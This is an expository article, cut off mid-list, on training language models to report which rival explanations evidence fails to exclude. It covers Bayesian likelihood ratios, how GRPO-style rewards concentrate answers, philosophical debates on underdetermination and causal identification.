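# Training language models to report which rival explanations their evidence fails to exclude

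## What it means to report the explanations that evidence leaves open

Evidence often fits more than one explanation. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to pick one and argue for it as if no other fit. Researchers now test and train models to recognise these cases and describe the explanations that the evidence doesn't rule out.

A shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each could have bought ten apples and no oranges, eight apples and one orange, six and two, four and three, two and four, or no apples and five oranges. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence does not settle which of several explanations to believe. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*.

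The prices and the total are the evidence. Each of the six combinations is a rival explanation, a different account of the same evidence that would make a difference if it were true. Together they form the admissible set, which is all the explanations in the space being considered that are consistent with the evidence. The count of six depends on that space, because it assumes the shopper bought only whole fruit at full price. If the shopper then mentions that the bag held seven pieces of fruit, five combinations are ruled out and the only one left is four apples and three oranges.

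Even before that remark, the evidence settled some questions. Did the shopper buy an even number of apples? Yes, because all six combinations contain an even number. Xu and Guan (2026), in *SILICA*, a test of language models on small invented languages, turn this into a definition. Write $H$ for the explanations under consideration, $E$ for the evidence and $q$ for the question. The surviving explanations, and the answers they give, are

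$$V(E) = \{h \in H : h \text{ fits } E\}, \qquad A(q,E) = \{\text{the answer } h \text{ gives to } q : h \in V(E)\}.$$

The evidence settles $q$ when $A(q,E)$ has exactly one member, however many explanations remain. In one puzzle, the clues leave 16 possible languages. All 16 translate the word "helu" as FOX, so the clues settle its meaning. Eight of the languages put the subject first and eight put the verb first, so the word order is still undetermined.

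### Three reasons a question stays open

In the bag of fruit example, there was too little data so far. One more ordinary fact, the number of pieces, settled the question, so the sensible response was to find it out.

Sometimes collecting more data of the same kind cannot show which explanation is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a correlation between playing violent video games and behaving aggressively in the playground. The games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or something else, such as bullying or parental neglect, may cause both. A survey of a million children would measure the correlation more exactly but would not rule out any of the three explanations. When two explanations predict the same observations of a given kind, they are observationally equivalent with respect to that kind, and only a different kind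 of observation or an outside assumption can distinguish between them. Philosophers dispute whether some rival explanations would remain possible after every possible observation, and statisticians have worked out, for many causal questions, what a given kind of data can determine.

A question can also be too vague to have one answer. Suppose we now know that the bag in the earlier example holds four apples, which cost $4 in total, and three oranges, which cost $6. The shopper bought mainly apples if we go by the number of fruits, but not if we go by the money spent. More evidence about the bag wouldn't settle the question, so the speaker has to say which meaning they intended.

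The three cases call for different next steps, so a model that answers "it is unclear" in all of them gives the reader very little help.

### When two explanations fit equally well

Bayes' rule, the theorem that gives the effect of evidence on probabilities, makes the idea of equal fit exact. For two incompatible explanations $h_1$ and $h_2$ and evidence $e$,

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid e)}{P(h_2 \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid h_1)}{P(e \mid h_2)} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}.$$

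The posterior odds, on the left, compare the two explanations after the evidence has come in. The prior odds, the last fraction, compare them before. The likelihood ratio, in the middle, compares how probable the evidence is under each explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* stresses that evidence enters the formula only through this ratio. If the evidence is equally probable under both explanations, the ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

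Suppose that before anyone sees the total, the probability of eight apples and one orange is 3%, the probability of two apples and four oranges is 1%, and the probabilities of all the combinations that cost $10 add up to 10%. The total then rules out every other combination, and the two probabilities rise to 30% and 10%. The evidence was informative, since both probabilities grew tenfold. But the odds between the two combinations are still three to one, so any preference for the eight apples must come from something other than the receipt.

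Repeating the same kind of observation does not help distinguish two observationally equivalent explanations, because the likelihood ratios of independent observations multiply and each of these ratios is 1. A useful test would look for an observation that has a different probability under each explanation.

The preference can still be reasonable. Prior odds can rest on how common a disease is, how simple a hypothesis is, or whether it offers a believable mechanism. A doctor who suspects the common illness before the rare one is reasoning well, but should attribute that preference to the base rate and not to the symptoms.

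Outside arithmetic puzzles, evidence can also fit one explanation better than another. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who might have appendicitis or a kidney stone. Both diagnoses are compatible with the symptoms, but one may make them more probable. If the symptoms were twice as probable with appendicitis as with a kidney stone, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and the evidence would favour appendicitis without excluding a kidney stone. Under the Law of Likelihood, evidence supports one hypothesis over another exactly when the evidence is more probable under the first (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*). A careful report therefore distinguishes explanations that the evidence fails to exclude from explanations that it supports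 equally well.

### The four parts of a good report

When a question may be open, a good report covers four things:

1. whether the evidence settles the question;
2. which explanations survive;
3. which assumption would favour one of them;
4. which observation would separate them.

In the fruit example, the evidence leaves six possible combinations of apples and oranges in the bag. If we assume that the shopper wanted at least one orange and otherwise as many apples as possible, the bag holds eight apples and one orange. Counting the pieces would settle the question whichever combination is correct, because the six contain ten, nine, eight, seven, six and five pieces.

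If just one of the three accounts explains the whole video game correlation, two comparisons could help show which one. The correlation favours the first account, that games cause aggression, only if we assume that neither temperament nor home life affects which children play. To test that account, researchers could assign games to children at random and observe them on the playground. The groups should differ in aggression if games cause it, but not if either of the other accounts is right. This experiment would not distinguish a taste for violence from the effects of neglect. To do that, researchers could compare children whose homes are equally troubled or untroubled. The correlation should disappear among these children if neglect explains all of it. The fourth part should therefore state which explanations a given result would rule out, because "do an experiment" is too vague.

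The second part can always go wrong, because nobody can be sure of having listed every rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that medicine may not have identified every disorder a patient could have. A probability calculated from known candidates is an upper bound, because an unlisted rival could lower it. Outside closed puzzles, a report that claims to list every rival should therefore specify the space that was searched.

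US intelligence analysts already work to a similar standard. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires them to explain the uncertainty behind major judgments and to assess plausible alternative hypotheses. They must also state any assumption that serves as the "linchpin" of an argument and, where appropriate, name the indicators that would change the judgment. But they "should not avoid difficult judgments" merely to lower the risk of being wrong. The equivalent fault in a model is false abstention, which means declining to answer a question that the evidence settles. For example, once the shopper has mentioned seven pieces, the model should report "four apples and three oranges".

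### Why a confidence number is not enough

Models often express doubt by giving one answer with a confidence level, such as "eight apples and one orange, 30% confident." The reader cannot tell which other answers make up the remaining 70%, or what would reduce it.

The reader also can't tell what kind of doubt a confidence of 30% expresses. Someone multiplying two eight-digit numbers in their head might be 30% sure of the result too, but that question has one answer, and more careful thought would help them find it. More thought would not reveal what is in the bag, because the receipt fits six combinations. High confidence doesn't show that the evidence settles the question either. If the shopper almost never buys oranges, 95% confidence in ten apples may be justified, even though the receipt fits the other five combinations equally well. Xu and Guan make the same distinction. They treat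 confidence as a model's probability of being correct, whereas whether the evidence determines an answer depends on the evidence, the question and the explanations under consideration. When the answer is undetermined, they write, the right output is "not a lower-confidence guess" but the claim that the answer is underdetermined.

A Bayesian might argue that a probability for every explanation is all anyone needs in order to act, and this is largely right when a decision cannot wait, as when a surgeon has a feverish patient. Such a list is also much closer to a good report than one answer with one probability, since it at least names the explanations that the evidence leaves open. But it omits where the probabilities came from and how to narrow down the explanations. Odds of sixty-forty in favour of appendicitis could reflect the symptoms or only the base rate, and the list does not show that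 the surgeon should order a blood count and a urine test. A report can include the probabilities alongside the assumption and the test.

### How training favours a single answer

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue text but does not yet reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave one such model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with unrelated facts about governors, gambling law and the calendar. Supervised fine-tuning continues the next-token training on chosen examples of questions with good answers, which teaches the model to reply in the same form. If the examples always give one explanation, the model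 learns to give one explanation.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a second model trained on human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) coined, the score comes from an automatic check that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise.

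Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a method for turning such scores into training updates. For each question the model produces a group of answers, and each answer's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation of the scores are both 0.5. The two correct answers get an advantage of +1 and become more likely, while the two wrong ones get −1 and become less likely.

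Suppose such a training set included the fruit question, with "four apples, three oranges" in the answer key because the question's writer had that bag in mind. A reply that the total leaves six possibilities would always fail the check, while a guess would sometimes pass. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students in an exam and argue that training and evaluation both reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

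The reward also favours making the same guess every time. Suppose that appendicitis is the recorded diagnosis in 60% of cases that look like the one above, and a kidney stone in 40%. A model that names each diagnosis as often as it occurs scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average. A model that always names appendicitis scores 0.60, but it never mentions a kidney stone, which is the correct diagnosis in 40% of cases. Puri and colleagues argue more generally that this kind of training teaches a model to give its single most likely answer and can suppress plausible alternatives.

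*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) argues that training can concentrate a model's probability on one answer even when the checker accepts every admissible one. The reward is the same whether the model spreads its probability over all the correct answers or puts it all on one, so the reward does not preserve the spread. Chance and the model's starting probabilities determine which answer comes to dominate, and GRPO amplifies the influence of both. An answer that is already common appears more often in each group of samples, receives more of the positive updates and becomes more common still. With eight samples per question, an explanation with a probability of 1% has about an 8% chance of appearing, and it gets no positive update unless it does. In a toy setting with three correct outputs, Lochab and colleagues found that probability concentrated on the output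 the model had favoured at the start, or on an arbitrary one when all began equal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by another route. It shows that infinitely many distributions over answers earn the maximum reward, and that in realistic conditions training drives a model towards a handful of valid outputs.

These arguments are about what a model produces over repeated attempts at a question, so they do not prove that it would fail to list several explanations in one reply if asked. *HypoSpace* (2025) found that the models it tested often proposed valid explanations but kept returning to a small part of the admissible set. This suggests that the narrowness is real, but the result alone cannot show that the reward caused it.

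## What philosophers say about rival theories that fit the same evidence

Nobody can check a scientific theory against all its possible rivals the way anyone can check that the shopper's receipt allows exactly six combinations. Philosophers have argued for over a century about how much this matters. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, raised the problem for physics in the early 1900s. W. V. O. Quine, an American philosopher, extended it to all knowledge in the 1950s.

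The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two theses in philosophers' work on this problem. Under holist underdetermination, when a prediction based on several assumptions fails, the failure does not show which assumption is false. Contrastive underdetermination is the possibility that a different theory may account for the same evidence equally well.

### When a prediction fails

A hypothesis $H$ yields a prediction $O$ only with the help of auxiliary assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ about instruments, surroundings and other theories. If the prediction fails, logic permits one conclusion:

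$$(H \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \Rightarrow O, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \neg O \Rightarrow \neg(H \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n).$$

At least one of the assumptions is false, and it could be any of them.

Nineteenth-century astronomers met this problem twice. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. The calculations of Adams and Leverrier led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so in 1859 Leverrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. This time there was no such planet and Newton's theory was wrong. Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit.

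When evidence contradicts a combination of beliefs, probability can show how much to doubt each one, which logic alone cannot do. Suppose an astronomer before 1846 was 95% sure of Newton's theory and, independently, 60% sure that there were only seven planets. Suppose also that Uranus's odd orbit was impossible if both beliefs were true and equally probable in every other case. After seeing the orbit, the astronomer should be 88% sure of Newton's theory and only 7% sure that there were seven planets. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, makes the general point that a probabilistic account can trace the effect of evidence on each hypothesis separately. But the results depend on the starting probabilities, and similar ones for Mercury's orbit would have favoured Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

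Duhem thought that no single experiment could decide between two theories. The theory that light is a stream of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Léon Foucault's experiment showed that light travels faster in air. Duhem argued that this proved only that something in the particle theory's set of assumptions was wrong, not that the mistake was the particles themselves. Physicists could have kept the particles by changing other assumptions, though he did not think they should have. Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, explains that Duhem relied on scientists' "good sense" to decide when to stop making such changes. Quine went further and held that we could keep any belief by changing enough others, if necessary by "pleading hallucination". Larry Laudan answered that people may be able to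 do this, but nobody had shown that it would always be reasonable.

After a failed test, then, a useful report names the hypothesis and also the auxiliary assumptions that someone has a reason to doubt.

### The argument from equivalent rivals

The standard historical case for the contrastive thesis is a dispute about moving clocks and rods. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz held that space contains an ether, a medium with its own state of rest, and that motion through it slows clocks and shrinks rods. Einstein's special relativity predicts the same effects without an ether. Once Lorentz's theory is suitably adjusted, the two theories agree on every possible measurement of the clocks and rods, and no measurement can determine which state of motion is rest in the ether. Lorentz kept defending the ether long after Einstein's 1905 paper.

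Some philosophers build a general argument for scepticism about science on the possibility of such pairs. Tulodziecki sets it out as two premises, from which the conclusion follows:

1. Every theory has rivals that contradict it but have exactly the same observable consequences.
2. Having the right observable consequences is the only thing that counts, as a matter of evidence, in a theory's favour.
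3. So evidence never gives us a reason to believe a theory over all of its rivals.

Scientific theories describe many things nobody observes directly, such as electrons and the distant past, so it matters a great deal whether the premises are true.

The first premise requires a rival for every theory, but real examples like Lorentz's are scarce. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher who holds that science aims only to be right about what we can observe, constructed some from Newton's mechanics. Newton believed in absolute space, so in his theory the solar system has some velocity through it. His laws predict the same observations for any constant velocity $v$, and each value of $v$ gives a different theory. Acuña, in *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence*, replies that $v$ never contributed to any prediction. Physicists can restate the mechanics so that acceleration is still defined but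 absolute velocity is not, and the rivals then no longer differ.

André Kukla offered recipes for constructing a rival to any theory $T$. One rival claims that all of $T$'s observable consequences are true but $T$ is false. Another claims that the world obeys $T$ when somebody is looking and behaves differently when nobody is. Stanford (2001), in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, objected that such recipes merely replace the problem with the familiar philosophical puzzle of a demon who might be deceiving us about everything. Tulodziecki argues that a recipe guaranteed to produce a rival for every theory threatens all knowledge equally, and so poses no special threat to science.

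Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with many of these manufactured rivals. Norton's example is a geology in which the world was created in 4004 BC with its fossils already in the rock. Creation in 4004 BC by itself gives no reason to expect those fossils. To match standard geology, the rival needs an extra clause saying that the world began with exactly the fossils an ancient earth would have left. This clause raises the likelihood ratio to 1, but it lowers the prior probability enough to cancel the gain, because creation with precisely those fossils is just one of the countless ways a creation could have gone. The contents of the clause also have to come from standard geology, and nothing in the rocks favours 4004 BC over 8008 BC or, as Norton adds, last Tuesday.

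### Evidence beyond a theory's own predictions

Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked both premises in 1991. Singh (2022), in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, breaks their case against the first into three claims: new instruments change what counts as observable, theories need auxiliary assumptions to make predictions, and those assumptions change as knowledge grows. Two theories that make the same observable predictions today may therefore make different ones later, so a judgement that they are equivalent holds only for a given state of science.

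One reply is that a theory could have some equivalent rival at every moment, even if no single rival lasts. In *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice*, Acuña and Dieks (2013) think Laudan and Leplin's reasoning is essentially right but proves less than they claimed. It shows that science has tools that may resolve a deadlock between rival theories, but not that they will.

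Laudan and Leplin rejected the second premise, arguing that evidence can support a hypothesis that does not predict it. For example, the theory of continental drift implies that every region once had a different climate and that iron-bearing rocks of different ages line up differently with the earth's magnetic pole. Magnetic readings confirm the claim about rocks, which supports the theory. The theory in turn supports the claim about climate, even though that claim alone predicts nothing about magnetism.

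A correct prediction may provide no evidence for a theory. Suppose someone proposes that reading scripture brings on puberty in boys, makes a thousand boys read it from the age of seven, and finds nine years later that all of them have reached puberty. The prediction came true, but the boys would have reached puberty anyway.

The philosopher Samir Okasha objected that the argument about indirect support relies on two incompatible principles: evidence for a consequence of a theory supports the theory, and evidence for a theory supports its other consequences. If both always held, anything could support anything. This morning's rain would support the claim "it rained this morning and the moon is made of cheese", and so would support the claim that the moon is made of cheese. The objection succeeds against the principles as stated, but calculating with probabilities avoids the absurd result.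 Rain makes the combined claim more probable by confirming its first half, but doesn't change the probability that the moon is made of cheese. Magnetic readings, by contrast, can raise the probability of past climate change, because continental drift would have caused both.

This affects how a report should use the word "equivalent". Two theories can entail exactly the same observations but assign different probabilities to others, in which case evidence can favour one of them. Norton accepts that, on a Bayesian account, only the prior odds separate theories that assign the same probability to every possible observation.

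Norton also argues that the two theories in each of the famous pairs may be one theory in different words. A philosopher who proves in a few pages that two theories agree on every observation has to show that their structures correspond closely, and theories that similar may not be distinct. In the 1920s, for example, physicists had matrix and wave versions of quantum mechanics and soon showed that they were equivalent. Norton treats Lorentz's theory similarly, as Einstein's plus a superfluous ether. Bradley (2019) rejects that reading in *The Non-Equivalence of Einstein and Lorentz* and offers the pair as a counterexample to Norton's strategy. Whoever is right, a list of rival explanations should not count a rewording as a second explanation.

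A few individual cases are harder to dismiss. General relativity permits universes with different overall shapes that no observer could tell apart, even one who lived forever. John Manchak argued in 2009 that this is true even if we assume that the laws we find locally hold everywhere, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. Because the sweeping argument fails, anyone who says that no data could settle a question has to show it for that particular question, as statisticians do by proof for many causal questions.

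### Rivals that nobody has thought of

Most open questions in science involve rival theories that make different predictions. The philosopher Lawrence Sklar used the term "transient underdetermination" for cases where the evidence so far supports the rivals about equally well, but later evidence could favour one over another. For example, particle and wave theories of light both explained refraction. The wave theory gained support in the nineteenth century, when an experiment found a bright spot at the centre of a round object's shadow, as the theory predicted.

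Kyle Stanford's *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* argues that even a temporary failure of evidence to decide between theories is serious if it keeps happening. In field after field, Stanford says, scientists could think of only one or a few theories that the evidence supported well, and later inquiry turned up a radically different theory that the same evidence had supported just as well. This happened in mechanics between Aristotle and Descartes, between Descartes and Newton, and between Newton and the present. The earlier scientists had never conceived of the later theories. Stanford infers that our best theories today probably also have equally well-supported rivals that no one has conceived of.

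Philip Kitcher's reply to worries about merely possible rivals was "give us a rival explanation", and then we can judge whether it is serious. This reply works well against skeptical scenarios such as a deceiving demon, but less well against Stanford's argument about unconceived rivals, because nobody can produce a rival that nobody has conceived.

Another possible reply is that science now has far more people and better instruments, so its early record is a poor guide. That would weaken the inference, but it needs evidence that scientists have become better at thinking of alternatives. More people trained in the same theory might all miss the same alternative. Stanford grants that history offers only fallible support. A theory that is later replaced can still be useful, since astronomers used Newton's false theory to find Neptune.

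Stanford's argument is strongest for fundamental theories, such as the theories of mechanics he uses as examples. For more ordinary questions, there may be a more relevant record. A hospital could count how often a patient's final diagnosis was on the doctors' first list. That count would be better evidence of whether doctors have thought of the next patient's diagnosis than the rejection of Aristotle's physics is.

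### Choosing among the survivors

When several theories fit the evidence, people usually go on to choose one by inference to the best explanation. Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* describes this as inferring a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than any available competitor. A detective reasons this way when concluding that the butler did it because no other suspect accounts for the muddy boots.

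The best-known objection comes from van Fraassen (1989), in *Laws and Symmetry*. We can compare only the explanations that somebody has proposed, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". Write $L$ for the claim that the truth is somewhere in the lot. For any explanation $h$ in the lot,

$$P(h) = P(L) \times P(h \mid L).$$

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the feverish patient has either appendicitis or a kidney stone, and a 60% chance that it is appendicitis if it is one of the two. The probability of appendicitis is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, so the best explanation on the list is still more likely to be false than true. Even a complete list would not always help. In a race between six closely matched horses, the favourite is the most likely to win but will probably lose.

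Van Fraassen considered and rejected several defenses of believing the best available theory. One is that evolution has given us a talent for finding the right hypotheses. He replied that natural selection favored traits that helped our ancestors survive, which doesn't guarantee true theories of quarks. Another is that we have no choice but to pick from the theories we have. He replied that a forced choice reveals little about what the chooser believes. A walker trapped in the mountains may leap a crevasse because staying put means freezing, without thinking that the leap will probably succeed.

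He also argued that our best theory is probably false, because it is like a random draw from all the theories that would explain the evidence equally well, and most of those are false. This went too far, and he admitted in the same chapter that he thought he knew what was wrong with the argument. We usually know more about a theory than that it explains the evidence as well as its rivals do.

Philosophers still disagree about how much the objection has to assume. *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality* (Shaffer, 2021) takes it to require that the truth is always more likely to lie outside the lot than inside, which would be very hard to establish. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, assumes much less. It argues that the lot *may* well be bad, so anyone who moves from "best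 available" to "probably true" needs a reason to think that the truth is probably in the lot. The formula supports this argument, since $P(h)$ cannot exceed one half unless $P(L)$ does.

Other replies change the rule or the justification for it. Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots*, argues that the objection refutes only badly formulated versions of inference to the best explanation. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, denies that comparing an explanation with its rivals is what justifies believing it. This view has some merit, because some tests do more than compare explanations. If researchers assign a treatment at random and the treated group recovers far more often, that result would be very improbable unless the treatment worked. This holds even if recovery has other causes that nobody has listed, because random assignment spreads those causes over both groups.

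Van Fraassen accepts that if we already have good reason to think the truth is among certain explanations, and want to choose one, we should choose the best. But he denies that inference to the best explanation can give us that reason.

### Simplicity and prior probability

When theories fit the evidence equally well, many people choose the simplest, and researchers have measured a preference for simple hypotheses in language models too. One version of this preference follows from the laws of probability, because a theory plus an extra claim that explains nothing can never be more probable than the theory alone. For example, adding an undetectable substance to an account of digestion cannot make the account more probable.

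A preference for the neater account is harder to defend. Van Fraassen suggests that the accounts we find simple may only be those that suit our abilities. A frog that notices small moving things catches plenty of flies, but its success doesn't show how many motionless enemies are watching it. Even if the universe as a whole were simple, a part of it could still be complicated. Norton argues that an appeal to simplicity is often an imprecise way of appealing to facts about the case. For example, a doctor who prefers to diagnose one disease rather than two at once is often relying on the low chance of catching both.

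Tulodziecki argues that qualities such as simplicity, scope and explanatory power seldom settle real scientific disputes in a general way, because serious rival theories usually all have some of them. Whether these qualities help depends on the details of the case.

Prior probabilities are easier to defend when a reader can check their source, as with the base rate of a disease. Two people with different priors can then at least see why they disagree.

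### Leaving room for the unlisted

If a list gives all the probability to the explanations on it, ruling one out can make the others look more certain than the evidence justifies. Suppose the report on the patient gives appendicitis 60% and a kidney stone 40%, and a urine test then rules out the stone. Appendicitis rises to 100%, but only because the list omitted other possible causes, such as an ovarian cyst or an inflamed bowel, which the doctors have not ruled out.

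The remedy is to add an entry for "something else", which covers explanations nobody has named. If that entry gets 20%, appendicitis gets 48% and a kidney stone gets 32%. Ruling out the stone now raises appendicitis to about 71%, if the test result was as probable under the unnamed explanations as under appendicitis. The extra entry doesn't change the ratio of appendicitis to kidney stone, which is still three to two.

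The reserve, the probability set aside for unlisted explanations, should grow when all the listed ones predict the evidence poorly. If a new symptom has a 1% chance under each of the two diagnoses and a 5% chance if the cause is something else, the reserve rises from 20% to 56%, and the sensible response is to look for a new diagnosis. An astronomer studying Mercury's orbit in 1860 could have listed faulty measurements and an unseen planet, Vulcan, but not general relativity. Each failed search for Vulcan was a reason to give more weight to unlisted explanations.

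The 5% is the weak point, because "something else" makes no definite predictions. Nobody can calculate how probable it makes a symptom, so the size of the reserve is partly a matter of judgement. It should be zero for the fruit puzzle, where arithmetic rules out a seventh combination. For a diagnosis, it can be estimated from past cases. For a new fundamental theory, the history that Stanford describes is almost the only guide, so the honest choice is to report a rough range or no number.

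### Which rivals belong in a report

Listing every logical possibility would be useless, and for most questions nobody could finish the list. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of data points. Someone can also invent a rival to any claim, so including invented rivals would make every question look open. The shopper's seven pieces of fruit would no longer settle anything, because a demon might have forged the receipt.

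A rival explanation is worth reporting when there is a reason to take it seriously apart from its fit with the evidence, such as a known mechanism, a similar past case or a respectable base rate. It should also change something the reader would believe or do. Tulodziecki points out that a faked moon landing can be made compatible with the photographs and rock samples by inventing enough accomplices, but that this does not make it a serious competitor. Anyone who leaves out an unpopular explanation should be able to give a reason other than its unpopularity.

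A serious rival that predicts exactly the same observations belongs on the list, with a warning that more data of that kind won't distinguish between the explanations, but there is no need for a separate entry if the two differ only in wording.

A report may say which explanation it favours if it gives the grounds and claims no more than they support. Saying "Appendicitis is the more likely of the two" requires only a comparison, while saying "The patient probably has appendicitis" requires a probability above one half with the reserve included. The doctors in the example do not have that probability until the urine test comes back.

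## How causal inference works out what data can and cannot settle

Statisticians and economists can sometimes prove that a kind of data will never settle a question, however much of it anyone collects. They have developed such proofs furthest for questions about cause and effect. Suppose half the people in a very large study take a treatment. Of those who take it, 70% recover, compared with 40% of those who don't. How much does the treatment help?

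Perhaps people took the treatment more or less by chance. The two groups are then alike in every other way, and the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 30 percentage points, an effect of 0.30. Or perhaps a hidden trait, such as a strong constitution, decides who takes it. Everyone with the trait takes the treatment and has a 70% chance of recovery, which would be the same without it. Nobody without the trait takes the treatment, and their chance is 40% either way. The effect is then zero. Both accounts produce the same table:

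| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 35% | 15% |
| Untreated | 20% | 30% |

As with the video game correlation, a larger study would not favour either account.

### What it takes for data to fix an answer

Economists met this problem early, because they can rarely run experiments on a market. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, considers an economist who observes only the price of a good and the quantity sold. Buyers want less as the price rises and sellers offer more, so each observation lies where the demand and supply curves happen to cross. Suppose the true equations are

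$$q = 12 - 2p + u \ \text{ (demand)}, \qquad q = p + v \ \text{ (supply)},$$

where $q$ is the quantity, $p$ is the price, and $u$ and $v$ are random shifts that nobody observes. Koopmans imagines a prankster who adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and passes off the result as demand. With these numbers the fake equation is

$$q = 8 - p + \tfrac{1}{3}(2u + v).$$

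The false demand curve slopes downwards, as it should, but it implies that raising the price by one unit cuts demand by one unit, when the true figure is two. No number of observations would reveal the error, because every price and quantity that satisfies the true equations also lies on this curve.

Suppose that rain affects how much of a crop farmers can supply but not how much buyers want. Any mixture of the supply and demand equations then contains rainfall, which has no place in a demand equation, so a mixture can no longer be mistaken for one. Wet and dry years move the supply curve while the demand curve stays put, so the sales data trace out the demand curve. The data still cannot settle the supply equation, because a mixture that contains rainfall still looks like a supply equation.

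Data can also settle part of an equation. In another of Koopmans's examples, demand depends on this year's income and last year's. The observations reveal the relative importance of the two incomes but not how strongly buyers respond to price.

Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, turned these examples into a general definition. A structure $S$ is a complete account of how the observations arise, made up of equations and a probability distribution for the unobserved disturbances. It generates one distribution of the observed variables, $H(y \mid S)$. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of structures under consideration and $S_0$ the true one. A quantity $\theta$ is identifiable if, for every $S$ in $\mathcal{S}$,

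$$H(y \mid S) = H(y \mid S_0) \text{ for all } y \quad \Rightarrow \quad \theta(S) = \theta(S_0).$$

In other words, all the structures that would produce the same data give the same value. The puzzle about the word "helu" had the same form, since every language that fitted the clues gave it the same meaning. For a model whose structures differ only in a parameter's value, *A general theory of identification* (Bojinov, 2020) gives the usual definition, which is roughly that different values must produce different distributions. Lewbel (2018) found over two dozen terms for identification in econometrics alone, in *The Identification Zoo*.

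The definition assumes that the investigator knows the distribution exactly, as if from unlimited data, so a quantity can be identifiable even when a small sample leaves it uncertain. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives a current example of a quantity that is not identifiable. Suppose developers evaluate a change to a language model using only scores from a second model that is biased towards long replies. Scoring more replies makes the biased estimate more precise, but does not reveal how useful the change is to people.

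Whether a quantity is identifiable also depends on $\mathcal{S}$. The treatment table fixes the effect at 0.30 if $\mathcal{S}$ excludes hidden traits, but not if it includes them. Researchers may therefore be tempted to narrow $\mathcal{S}$ to make the quantity that interests them identifiable. Koopmans and Reiersol write that assumptions should never be chosen for this reason, but should come from prior knowledge and possibly from simplicity.

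### Causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model applies the same idea to causes in general. Pearl (2010), in *The Foundations of Causal Inference*, presents it as a generalisation of the equations that economists and social scientists used in the 1950s and 1960s. Each observed variable $V_i$ has an equation

$$v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i),$$

where $pa_i$ stands for the observed variables that directly affect it, called its parents, and $u_i$ for background factors that nobody records. A probability distribution over the background factors completes the model. Its graph has an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects, and a double-headed arrow between two variables that share a hidden cause.

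The expression $do(X=1)$ represents the action of setting treatment $X$ to 1 for everyone. It replaces the equation that normally determines $X$ with $X=1$ and leaves the other equations unchanged. The probability of recovery $Y$ after this action, $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$, can differ from $P(Y=1 \mid X=1)$, the recovery rate among people who chose the treatment.

The difference appears when treatment and recovery share a cause, which statisticians call confounding. In the hidden-trait account, 70% of the people who choose treatment recover. Half of all the people have the trait, so if everybody had to take the treatment, the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 55%. The rate would also be 55% if nobody took the treatment.

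A randomised trial makes this change in the real world by replacing whatever used to decide who gets the treatment with a coin toss. Recovery rates in the trial will be 70% and 40% if the no-confounding account is right, or 55% in both groups if the hidden trait explains the whole difference.

### How much of the graph data can reveal

Researchers often don't know which arrows to draw. Observations can rule out some graphs, because a graph implies that certain variables are unrelated once others are held fixed. Take the children who play violent video games, and suppose researchers also record how badly each child sleeps. Write $X$ for gaming, $Z$ for poor sleep and $Y$ for aggression. Here are three possible graphs:

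- $X \to Z \to Y$: gaming costs children sleep, and tired children become aggressive.
- $X \leftarrow Z \leftarrow Y$: aggressive children sleep badly, and sleepless children play more games.
- $X \leftarrow Z \to Y$: poor sleep causes both gaming and aggression.

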